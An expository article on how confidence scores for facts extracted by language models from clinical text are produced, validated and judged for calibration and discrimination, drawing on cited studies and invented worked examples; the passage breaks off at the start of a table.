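# Confidence scores for facts extracted by language models in two-stage pipelines: methods, calibration and limits

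## How two-stage extraction works

Information extraction turns free text into structured data that a computer can store, count and search. In medicine the text is usually a discharge summary, a nursing note or a radiologist's report. Hospitals, disease registries and researchers now use large language models for much of this work. Many of their systems have two stages. First, a language model called the extractor reads the document and writes out single facts. Each fact, or extraction, fills a named field, as in "tumour size: 2.3 cm". Then a validator, which may be another model, a set of rules or a statistical procedure, checks the extractions. It often gives each one a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the extraction is more likely to be correct. High-scoring extractions can go straight into a database or a patient's record, and a person reviews the rest.

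### One report, from text to decision

In an invented example, a radiologist reports on a chest X-ray: "Patchy opacity at the right base, probably atelectasis; pneumonia cannot be excluded. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." The radiologist sees a shadow that is probably a partly collapsed area of lung but might be an infection. There is also some fluid around the left lung, but no air around either lung. Hedging like "probably" and "cannot be excluded" is common. According to *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, most imaging studies contain some uncertainty, and expressing it without being evasive is among the hardest parts of writing a useful report.

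The extractor receives a prompt, which is the text that a user or a program gives to a language model. The prompt contains instructions, the report, and a list of three fields: pneumonia, pleural effusion and pneumothorax. For each field, the extractor must choose "present", "possible", "absent" or "not mentioned". The correct choice for pneumonia is "possible".

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of the token it then writes is called the token probability. After "pneumonia:", our extractor might assign 0.58 to "present" and 0.37 to "possible". Developers commonly set extractors to choose the most likely token, so ours would write "present". The 0.58 is the probability that the next token is "present", given the prompt and the text so far. It is not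 the probability that the patient has pneumonia, and it may differ from the probability that "present" is the correct reading of the report.

The answer also has to fit a database, so developers ask for structured output, which is text in a fixed machine-readable format, commonly JSON. The output must follow a schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from complex documents, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic enforce the schema by turning it into a grammar that blocks, at each step, any token that would break the format. If the schema allows four values for pneumonia, the model cannot output a fifth. This method can fail with large schemas. In the *ExtractBench* experiment, none of the output was valid for company filings with a 369-field schema.

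Even where it works, the guarantee covers only the form of an answer. The wrong answer "pneumonia: present" would still pass any format check. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, tested 21 models on both form and content, outside medicine. GPT-5.4, the top-ranked model overall, kept to the schema about 99% of the time, but only about 80% of its values matched the reference answers. Some of the shortfall is a matter of wording, because the matching was strict ("United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American"). The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where the provider allowed it.

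The validator then scores the three extractions. If it is a language model that reads the report alongside them, it is called a judge model. The judge model's scores below are invented, like the report. The pipeline uses an extraction without human review if its score is at or above the acceptance threshold, which is 0.90 in this example.

| Field | Extraction | Confidence score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
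| Pneumonia | present | 0.41 | send to a person |
| Pleural effusion | present | 0.97 | accept |
| Pneumothorax | absent | 0.98 | accept |

Because the validator scored the entry only 0.41, a reviewer opens the report, finds the phrase "cannot be excluded" and changes the entry to "possible". If the validator had made the same mistake as the extractor, it could have scored "present" at 0.95, and the error would have entered the record without review. A score of 0.97 means that 97 in 100 such extractions are correct only if the scores are calibrated, that is, if they match how often extractions turn out to be correct.

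### Scoring, accepting and correcting

A second-stage validator may score an extraction, accept or reject it outright, or rewrite it. Published systems often combine these jobs under one name, such as "verification" or "audit".

*Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026) presents CMR-EXTR, a compact model that extracts data from heart-MRI reports and adds confidence estimates based on three principles of quality assessment. The system's extractions were 99.65% accurate, so three or four in a thousand were wrong. A useful confidence score has to distinguish those few from the rest.

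A pipeline can accept or reject extracted facts without a numerical score. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to check the output of a large extraction from American discharge summaries. One rule flags a physical examination marked "Normal" that contains abnormal findings. If output breaks a rule, the extractor tries again. Such rules catch contradictions and malformed values, but they would accept "pneumonia: present" because nothing within that entry is inconsistent.

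Hospitals can combine rule-based checks with confidence scores. The review *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) outlines a process that begins with automatic checks of format, completeness and plausible ranges. A case goes to a human reviewer if it fails a check, if confidence is low, or if the document is unlike those the system was built for. The reviewer sees the supporting passage highlighted and records any correction.

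Having a model correct the extractions is more ambitious, but it added little in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026). The system extracts observations from synthetic conversations between nurses and patients into a schema of 193 possible observations. GPT-5.2 makes the first pass. A second prompt then gives it the transcript, the schema and its first answer, with instructions to remove unsupported items, repair those that break the schema, and add clearly supported ones that are missing. This second pass raised F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted items that are right) with recall (the share of the items in the text that the system found), from 80.27% to 80.36%. The test set held 2,552 observations, so the net gain is only a few items, and it doesn't show how many correct extractions the second pass spoiled.

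A correction also makes any earlier score useless. In the X-ray example, 0.41 is the score for "present" and does not apply to "possible". A pipeline that both scores and corrects therefore has to score the corrected value or leave it without a score.

### Two stages without a score

"Two-stage" can also describe a system with no confidence score and no validator. Three researchers at the Technical University of Munich built one for a 2026 competition at CL4Health, a workshop on language processing for patients. Competitors had to fill in a case report form, the standard questionnaire of a clinical study, from notes on emergency patients with shortness of breath. The form has 134 items. According to the organisers' *task definition*, the notes leave 95% of items unanswered, and the right entry for those is "unknown".

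*sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) describes a system that uses MedGemma-27B, an open medical model small enough to run on a hospital's own machines. For each note and item, the model first replies y or n to whether the note contains information about the item. If it replies n, the program records "unknown" and moves on. If it replies y, the program prompts it for the value in stage two. For a categorical item, the prompt lists the options (for chronic lung disease, they are certainly chronic, possibly chronic, certainly not chronic and unknown). For a measurement, the model must give the figure and unit as written in the note. Each question comes with ten worked examples. For our X-ray report, the model should reply y for pneumonia in stage one and then pick a value in stage two. No later step checks that value. A wrong n in stage one is also final, because the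 program skips stage two.

The team tested the parts by switching them on and off, a procedure called ablation. The measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible values of an item, so that a rare answer weighs as much as "unknown". Ordinary accuracy would be close to worthless here. Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms*, tried the trivial strategy of always answering "unknown" on 290 Italian notes with the same kind of form, and it was right 96.3% of the time. Its macro-F1 was 0.353. The Munich figures for MedGemma-27B, on the team's own development data, are these:

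| Macro-F1 | No worked examples | Ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Single stage | 0.330 | 0.572 |
| Two stages | 0.423 | 0.604 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Splitting the task raised the score by 0.093 without them and by 0.032 with them. The scores in the right-hand column may be somewhat too high, because the development data and the examples both came from the official training set. On the hidden test set, the full system scored 0.55. The best local open-source entry in English scored 0.57, and the overall winner, a closed-source system, scored 0.68.

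Sommer and colleagues also divide the outcomes into correct values, false alarms and misses. They label the columns as rates, but the three figures in each row add up to 100%, so they seem to be shares of the total. With the worked examples, adding the first stage cut false alarms from about 50% to 45% of the total and raised misses from about 10% to 15%. This is expected, because the first stage acts as a gate that blocks some real values as well as some invented ones. It returns a letter instead of a numeric score, so a hospital that wants fewer misses has no threshold to adjust.

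### Why a score is wanted

Extractors are right most of the time. Schwethelm and colleagues processed 300,720 discharge summaries, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the parts that rules could not handle. Three doctors compared samples of the output with the source text and found 92.2% to 99.8% of items correct, depending on the section of the summary. The run cost €1,894.61, less than one cent per summary.

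Doctors' time limits how much can be checked. They made 13,744 separate judgements, but these covered only 171 of some 300,000 cases for each section they reviewed. This shortage is common. *eCREAM-MedCorpus A Large-Scale Corpus of Clinical Notes for Italian* (2026) describes a collection of emergency notes in which only 5,746 are annotated by hand, all from one hospital and labelled for two conditions. Small error rates also add up within a patient's history. In the discharge summaries, 95.2% of past-history items were correct, but only 72.8% of histories were correct throughout. If the sample is representative, nearly 80,000 of the roughly 290,000 histories in the dataset contain at least one mistake, and these histories have not been identified.

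Reading the finished table would not reveal these errors, because they look like correct output. In one summary, the source listed "Stents x2" after two hip replacements, and the extraction recorded "Coronary Artery Stents", a common procedure, although the note never said the stents were in the heart. In another, a single dose of the diuretic furosemide became one dose per day with no end date. Both entries are well formed and medically plausible, so a reader would have to go back to the note to find the error, which is the work extraction was supposed to save. A good confidence score would direct readers to the entries most likely to need checking.

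Scoring extractions would not reveal every error, however. Of the 454 errors that the doctors recorded, 231 were omissions, items in the text that the extractor had left out, and a missing extraction cannot be scored. Forms like the one at CL4Health partly avoid this problem because every item must hold some value. An omission then appears as a wrong "unknown", which a validator can score like any other entry.

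### Early history

Researchers had language models assess their own answers before applying the idea to clinical text. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed the model its proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true" as the score. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%; with examples it improved. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used the simpler method of asking the model to state its confidence as a number. On trivia and science questions, the confidence that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2 stated was typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling the same models repeatedly. Asking for the number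 in a separate second step did not always improve calibration. For ChatGPT on trivia, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.068 when it gave the answer and number together and 0.131 when it gave the number afterwards. Gero, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Verification Improves Few-Shot Clinical Information Extraction*, applied self-checking to medical text. They prompted one model in four successive steps to extract items, look for omissions, quote the evidence for each item, and remove items the evidence does not support. In their example, the search for omissions adds "liver fibrosis" to a list of diagnoses, the quoted passage shows that the doctors had ruled it out, and the last step deletes it. Across several extraction tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the procedure raised F1 by 0.056 on average. It kept or dropped each item without producing a confidence score.

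## What counts as a correct extraction

An extraction can be "correct" in three senses. The text may support the extraction, so that the fact follows from the words on the page. The extraction may match what an expert reader would enter in the field under the rules of a particular registry, study or billing system. Or it may be true of the patient now, when someone uses the record. For most extractions the three agree. They come apart in three common situations, shown here with invented examples:

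| Extraction and source | Does the text support it? | Would an expert enter it? | Is it true of the patient now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acute kidney injury: present", from a line copied out of last week's note; the kidneys have since recovered | Yes | Yes, from this note alone | No |
| "Pneumonia: present", from "rule out pneumonia" | No, only "possible" | Depends on the rules | Not yet known |
| "Severe narrowing", from a scan report that overestimated it | Yes | Yes | No |

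Copied text is common because doctors often build today's note from yesterday's. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 173 notes that trainee doctors wrote in an American intensive care unit in 2022. Every note contained copied text, and in 149 of them (86%) the copied text contained at least one error. In 58 places, the copied text described a situation that had since changed. One note still included "stopping dobutamine" after staff had restarted the drug, which supports the heart. The reviewer, who worked alone, found these errors by checking the notes against medication records, test results and orders, which an extractor that receives only the note cannot do.

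A doctor who writes "rule out pneumonia" means that pneumonia is a possibility to be tested. How coders should record it depends on where the patient was treated. Under CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), the American rules for turning diagnoses into standard codes, coders treat a hospital inpatient's diagnosis that is "still to be ruled out" at discharge as if it were established. For outpatients, they leave out "rule out" diagnoses and record the symptom instead, such as a cough. Some researchers use billing codes as the reference standard for judging extractions, so "pneumonia: present" could be right for an inpatient and wrong for an outpatient with nearly the same words in the note.

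An error copied faithfully from the source is harder to detect, because the extraction matches the text. For *GeneReL*, a plant-genetics database, Park, Ha and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to extract 13,710 gene interactions from scientific papers, and 90.2% of them received a "high" confidence rating. The rating reflects how firmly a paper asserts an interaction and whether the pipeline parsed the claim properly. The researchers warn that it does not measure whether the interaction is real.

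### Coronary CT reports in San Diego

In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (November 2026), Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, compared the same extractions with both an expert's reading and a later test of the patient. They used reports of coronary CT angiography, a scan that shows narrowing in the heart's arteries. Some patients go on to invasive angiography, in which a doctor threads a thin tube to the heart and injects dye. Doctors treat this test as the reference for serious blockages. CT tends to overestimate narrowing, so an extractor can copy a CT report perfectly and still record something untrue.

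The extractor was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, running on the institution's own servers. For each of five arteries, it received a prompt with worked examples and placed every segment on a six-step scale: 0%, 1–24%, 25–49%, 50–69%, 70–99% or 100% narrowed. Each artery's value was that of its most narrowed segment. The prompt also set conventions that affected which answers were correct. For example, "mild to moderate" narrowing counted as 25–49%, and plaque with no stated degree of narrowing counted as 1–24%.

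The team computed ten measures of uncertainty. Two came from the token probabilities of the narrowing category. The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at the point where the model was least certain, and perplexity reflects how improbable the output was overall under the model. Two more were the model's ratings, given when prompted, of its own confidence and the report's ambiguity. The remaining six were the margin and perplexity of the tokens in the confidence rating, the ambiguity rating, and the output of an earlier step that extracted the findings section.

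For the expert reading, one of three outside radiologists recorded the narrowing described in each report. The extractor matched the radiologist exactly on 967 of 1,077 arteries (89.8%), and 103 of the 110 mismatches were off by one step. For the comparison with the patient, the team took 1,641 arteries from people who had invasive angiography within 90 days and checked only whether the two tests agreed on whether an artery was seriously blocked, meaning narrowed by at least 50% in the left main artery or 70% in the others. The two tests disagreed on 476 arteries (29.0%).

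The researchers then tried to predict both kinds of mismatch. They first used the reported narrowing, the amount of calcium in the arteries and which artery it was, then added the margin. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random mismatch receives a higher predicted risk than a random match (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

| | Mismatch with the radiologist | Disagreement with angiography |
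|---|---|---|
| AUROC without the margin | 0.805 | 0.618 |
| AUROC with the margin | 0.862 | 0.625 |
| Gain (95% confidence interval) | 0.057 (0.029 to 0.087) | 0.007 (−0.004 to 0.017) |
| P value of the gain | 0.001 | 0.245 |
| AUROC of the margin alone | 0.580 | 0.519 |

The margin was almost no help in finding misleading reports. It helped to find misread ones, but only in combination with the other information. When each score was used alone, perplexity (0.784) and stated confidence (0.727) did much better than the margin, which matters to a hospital that wants a single score and has no labelled data for fitting a model.

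Only some of the P values are corrected for the number of measures tested. The team applied the Holm correction, which raises P values when there are many tests, to the associations between each measure and each kind of mismatch. The abstract reports one of these corrected P values beside an uncorrected confidence interval, so the two appear to conflict. The odds of disagreement with angiography rose by a factor of 1.22 for each standard deviation of the margin. The confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.43 excludes 1, which would mean no association, but the P value is 0.118 because the correction raised it from 0.017. The P values for gains in AUROC, including those in the table, are all uncorrected, though the 0.001 would still be only 0.01 if multiplied by ten. For angiography, the stated ambiguity and its margin kept a weak association after correction, so the uncertainty measures gave at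 least a little information about the patient.

The calibration results show a similar contrast. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, so lower is better. Adding the margin improved it from 0.0788 to 0.0702 for mismatches with the radiologist, but only from 0.1968 to 0.1961 for disagreement with angiography. The margin alone scored 0.0917 on the first task, no better than predicting the average error rate of 10.2% for every artery. These scores and the study's calibration curves describe risks from a statistical model fitted to the hospital's own labelled data, so they do not establish that Llama's stated confidence was calibrated.

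The team had both references for 138 arteries. CT and angiography disagreed on 42 of them. The extractor read 38 of those 42 correctly (90%) and 84 of the other 96 (88%), so misreading was about equally common whether or not the tests agreed, though the sample is too small to rule out a weak association. In the larger groups, sending the more uncertain half of the arteries to a reviewer would have caught 69 of the 110 misreadings. The same cutoff would not have helped find disagreements between the tests, because it would have flagged 44% of the arteries where they disagreed and 46% of those where they agreed.

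The references have weaknesses too. Only one radiologist read each report, so some of the 110 "errors" may be differences between readers, and the team chose the reports by hand. Llama also extracted the angiography results, though it was 97.7% accurate in a check of 480 arteries. More than half of the eligible arteries were excluded because the angiography report gave no figure for them, and healthy arteries were the most likely to be excluded. The two tasks also differ in difficulty, since one required an exact match on six steps and the other only agreement about a single cutoff, so the size of the contrast could change in another study. Its direction is unsurprising, because the extractor saw only the report, and it is seldom possible to tell from a report that the scan misled the radiologist.

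### Facts the extractor leaves out

Omissions, which receive no confidence score, were the most common error when Schwethelm and colleagues extracted information from discharge summaries. Fabrications, items with no support in the text, were rare, and doctors found only 14. One summary listed insulin among the patient's medications before admission, but insulin was missing from the extracted list. A list with such an omission can be dangerous even if every entry on it is correct and deserves a high score.

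Omissions also affect measured accuracy. The team divided the number of correct items by the sum of correct, wrong and missed items. For past medical history, 97.5% of the extracted items were right and the extractor found 97.5% of the items in the text, but accuracy by this formula was 95.2%. An evaluation limited to scored extractions would not show this difference.

With a fixed form like the one at CL4Health, a validator can score "not found" answers too. *ExtractBench* separates three states: a value, an explicit null (the model's entry for "nothing here") and a field missing from the output. Another benchmark named *ExtractBench*, for business documents, treats a null and a missing field alike and gives credit for either when the document has no value for the field. This can inflate a system's score on a mostly empty form. At CL4Health, a validator could look accurate by approving every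 "unknown", including the wrong ones. Developers can avoid this by reporting results for filled and empty fields separately.

Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, account for empty fields by instructing a judge model to penalise values that are wrongly missing. Their tool, which they tested outside medicine, gives one score to each top-level field and one to the whole output. If a field is a list, such as a patient's medications, a low score could indicate that something is missing but not what. A second search for omissions, like the one Gero and colleagues added to their pipeline, can recover some missed facts, which can then be scored individually. Someone has to read a sample of the source documents in full to estimate how many facts are still missing.

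An extraction also has to distinguish "not found" from "absent". Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested this distinction on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical formulas, such as the HEART score for chest pain. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each input as present, absent or unknown. A program then asked a simulated doctor about any unknown that could change the patient's risk category, and it chose the right category in 99.4% of cases. When the program treated unknown inputs as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and it put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. Real case reports also lack needed inputs, and only 52% of the 584 tested contained enough information to settle the category.

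The "unknown" label also made some extraction failures harmless. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, missed 17% of the findings that the notes recorded as absent, but it marked them "unknown", so the program asked about them instead of guessing.

### Strict and relaxed matching

An evaluator needs a rule for when an extraction matches a reference entry. The strict rule in *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) requires the same category and the same wording after the text is cleaned up. Its relaxed rule also accepts an extraction if one wording contains the other. The relaxed rule in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) requires that the words two passages share make up at least half of all the words they cover together.

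If the reference entry is "small left pleural effusion" and the extractor produces "pleural effusion", the strict rule counts this as an error. Both relaxed rules count it as correct, since the shorter phrase lies inside the longer one and covers two of its four words. But unless a separate field records whether the finding is present, they would also count "pneumothorax" as correct for "no pneumothorax", which reverses the meaning.

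The choice of matching rule can change a result more than the choice of model does. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), the same outputs on one group of tasks had an average F1 of 20.7 under strict matching, 42.7 under medium and 71.3 under lenient. Many of the apparent errors had the right content with extra detail, shorter phrasing or a different division between fields. On other tasks in the same benchmark, the rule made little difference. Developers can also set a separate rule for each field. In the first *ExtractBench*, identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by 0.1%, and a language model compares free text for meaning.

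The matching rule also affects which confidence score looks best. Zhu, Liang and Zhu (2026), in *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision-Language Models*, showed this for clinical prediction, a different task from extraction. They kept the same 23,254 predictions and uncertainty scores and changed only how the predictions were marked right or wrong. On intensive-care data, this reversed the ranking of two scores, LogTokU and Self-Certainty. When a small answer-matching model did the marking, LogTokU had an AUROC of 0.440 and Self-Certainty 0.512. When a large language model did it, LogTokU had 0.586 and Self-Certainty 0.525.

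Two human reviewers also judged 450 of the predictions. Exact matching agreed with them best, rejecting 4 of 229 correct answers and accepting none of the 221 wrong ones, whereas the large language model accepted 16 wrong ones. The models had to choose from short lists of permitted answers, so exact matching had few paraphrases to reject. Exact matching would probably do worse on free text.

### Disagreement between experts

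Experts who read the same report do not always record the same thing. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on radiology and pathology reports from three European hospitals and, for most of the tasks, measured how well annotators agreed. On a 0-to-1 scale, annotator agreement on the count of dividing cells in melanoma reports was 0.99, and the model Mistral Small 3.1 scored 0.98. For the reason behind a pathology request in Dutch soft-tissue reports, agreement was only 0.47, and DeepSeek R1 scored 0.48. When agreement is this low, a low model score may reflect a vague field definition more than poor reading. Human disagreement does not explain every failure, though. On a field about revisions to melanoma reports, annotator agreement was 0.59, but Mistral Small scored 0.30.

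Some models scored above the human figure, but this does not show that they were more accurate than the expert annotators. The study compared the models with the final consensus, but compared the annotators with one another before they reached consensus. If two annotators each answer a yes/no field correctly 90% of the time and err independently, they agree on 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that is correct 85% of the time would score above that agreement rate despite being less accurate than either annotator.

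Evaluators must also decide what to do when the source is unclear. Schwethelm and colleagues left out any item that a doctor marked "ambiguous". For medications at discharge, this removed 551 of 2,281 judgements, and the accuracy of the rest was 97.2%. Counting the ambiguous items as correct would give about 98%, and counting them as wrong would give about 74%. Much of the ambiguity came from one doctor, who usually chose "ambiguous" when a note gave no strength for a drug, while the others approved the extraction. The doctors agreed that the model had captured everything in the text, so the 74% figure would be misleading. Still, such labels partly reflect who did the labelling, which would affect any validator trained or tested on them.

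### Errors in the reference standard

Reference labels can also be plainly wrong, especially if software produced them. *ClinicalBench* (2026) tests question answering on American hospital records. When an emergency physician audited its reference answers, 44% of the ratings were "fully correct" and 29.5% were "wrong". Answers about past conditions were wrong 56.7% of the time, because the software had taken "history of" a disease to mean the disease was over. A system that read those notes correctly would have been marked wrong. Goh and Mueller found major errors in every public structured-output dataset they studied, all outside medicine, and built four cleaner ones for their own tests.

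Human labels can also be incomplete. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements in medical text, first-pass annotators were usually right when they flagged an error (87% precision), but they found only 21% of the sections marked as wrong in a reference that included medical experts' judgements. If these first-pass labels had been the reference standard, most of the errors would have counted as correct text.

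Errors in the reference labels can make a well-calibrated confidence score look overconfident. Suppose a validator gives a score of 0.99 to 1,000 yes/no extractions, and 990 of them are correct. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong at random, about 30 of the correct extractions will count as errors, and measured accuracy will be about 96% even though true accuracy is 99%. As the extractor becomes more accurate, label errors account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

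An expert can recheck the cases where the extraction and the label disagree, but this can only lower the measured error rate. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader marked 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found that 15 were correct and another 15 had errors of no clinical importance. The error rate is 4.7% by the grader's marks, 3.8% once the 15 correct answers are no longer counted as errors, and 2.9% if only clinically important errors count. The oncologist did not review the 1,586 answers that the grader had passed, so all three figures leave out any errors among them. A fair recheck would also include a random sample of those answers.

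## Calibration and discrimination

Once evaluators have marked each extraction right or wrong, they can test a confidence score for calibration and discrimination. A score is calibrated if it matches how often extractions are correct, and it discriminates if correct extractions score higher than wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. A hospital needs calibration to know how many errors it is letting into its records, and discrimination to keep them out.

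Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, studied image and document classifiers, but their definition of calibration works equally well for extractions. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p from 0 to 1,

P(correct | score = p) = p

In words, among the extractions with score p, the share that are correct is also p. No real system meets this standard exactly. A finite sample could not prove that one did, because when a score can take any value between 0 and 1, too few extractions usually have the same score to measure the share that are correct.

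The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC. It is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one wrong extraction in which the correct one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

Two invented validators each score 1,000 extractions, of which 950 are correct. The constant validator gives every extraction 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 95% are correct, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is tied. A hospital using it could only accept all the extractions or none, and couldn't tell from the scores which 50 to check. The sorting validator gives every correct extraction 0.6 and every wrong one 0.5. Its AUROC is 1, and an acceptance threshold of 0.55 would accept all 950 correct extractions and reject all 50 errors. Its calibration is very poor, however, because all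 the extractions scored 0.6 are correct and none of those scored 0.5 are.

Published evaluations often leave out one of the two properties. In *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025) deliberately judged scores by discrimination and did not assess calibration. In medicine, the 2026 scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

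### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

Because exact scores seldom repeat, evaluators group similar ones into bins. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the size of each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

Here N is the number of extractions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. An invented sample of 100 extractions gives this result:

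| Score range | Extractions | Correct | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6–0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 20 | 16 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 60 | 57 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.04. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so scores that are too low in one bin don't cancel scores that are too high in another. The overall mean score (0.88) and overall accuracy (0.87) differ by only 0.01, so comparing them alone would miss most of the miscalibration.

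A reliability diagram plots the same table, with each bin's mean score on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence. In this sample, the 0.6–0.7 bin lies well above the line, the 0.7–0.8 bin well below it, and the top bin exactly on it. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a point based on 10 extractions looks the same as one based on 60. Error bars help show the difference.

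The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and outcome, needs no bins:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (s_i − y_i)²

Here s_i is the score of extraction i, and y_i is 1 if the extraction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct extraction with a score of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one with the same score adds 0.81. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, explains how to split the result into three parts:

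Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Despite its name, reliability is the squared calibration error, so a low value is good. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each score departs from the overall accuracy, and here a high value is good. Uncertainty is a × (1 − a), where a is the overall share of correct extractions. It depends on the extractor alone, and no validator can change it. The split is informative only when many extractions share the same score, as they do for the two invented validators:

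| | Constant validator | Sorting validator |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.405 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.1645 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.1645 |

The constant validator has a better Brier score than the sorting validator, even though it gives every fact the same score and so cannot identify any errors. The sorting validator gives correct facts 0.6 and errors 0.5, so the hospital could reduce its Brier score to zero by replacing 0.6 with 1 and 0.5 with 0. No such replacement would help the constant validator, because correct facts and errors would still have the same score.

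A Brier score is also hard to interpret without the uncertainty term, which is the score a validator would get by assigning every extraction the average accuracy. In the San Diego study of coronary CT reports, the margin alone scored no better than this baseline.

### How a low ECE can mislead

ECE tends to be low when nearly everything is correct. The heart-MRI system CMR-EXTR was 99.65% accurate, so a validator that gave each of its extractions a score of 1.00 would have an ECE of only 0.35% but would catch none of the errors. The results of Guo and colleagues show a milder version of this. Most of their models had an ECE of 4% to 10%, but ECE was 0.44% for photographs of house numbers and 0.85% for Reuters news articles. Error rates on those two datasets were only 1.98% and 2.97%, and the ratio of ECE to error rate was about the same as on the other datasets.

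A constant confidence score can also appear well calibrated by coincidence. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small test described in a forum post, GPT-4o had the best ECE because its unvarying confidence happened to match its unvarying accuracy.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If an evaluator merges the four bins in the worked example into two, 0.6–0.8 and 0.8–1.0, ECE drops from 0.04 to 0.01 although no score has changed. The lower bin now holds 20 extractions with a mean score of 0.70, and 14 of them are correct, so its gap is zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that binned ECE never exceeds the true value, and gives an example in which the true value is 0.5 but the two-bin figure is close to zero. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate the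 squared form of ECE from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

That proof concerns exact averages. In a real sample, chance also creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, which raise ECE. Narrow bins make this worse because each holds few extractions. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is above zero even for a perfectly calibrated model. For the 100 invented extractions, a perfectly calibrated validator would show an ECE of about 0.05 on average by chance, so the measured 0.04 is no evidence of miscalibration. Because the effect shrinks as the sample grows, ECE figures from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare, as Lane warns.

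ECE estimates can be imprecise. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, a June 2026 study of radiology cases rather than extraction, reported an ECE of 0.098 (95% confidence interval 0.074 to 0.211) for GPT-5's best scoring method and 0.119 (0.078 to 0.210) for Gemini 3 Pro's. The intervals are nearly the same, so these results don't establish which model was better calibrated.

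Most evaluators use bins of equal width. Because modern models give mostly high scores, the last few bins carry nearly all the weight in ECE, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) explains. Putting an equal number of extractions in each bin gives a less biased estimate, but a bin may then cover a wide range where scores are sparse. For an accurate extractor, scores are sparse at the low end of the scale, where a good validator would put the errors.

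### Why rare fields need their own figures

A pooled ECE can be low even when one field is badly calibrated. The constant validator gave 0.95 to 1,000 extractions, 950 of them correct, so its pooled ECE is zero. Suppose that 900 of these extractions came from a common field, with 873 correct (97%), and 100 came from a rare field, with only 77 correct. The score implies that 5% of extractions are wrong, but in the rare field 23% are wrong.

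*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) describes a similar pattern in 100 chest X-ray reports. The study used the extractor's token probabilities as the confidence score and physicians' annotations as the reference standard.

| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
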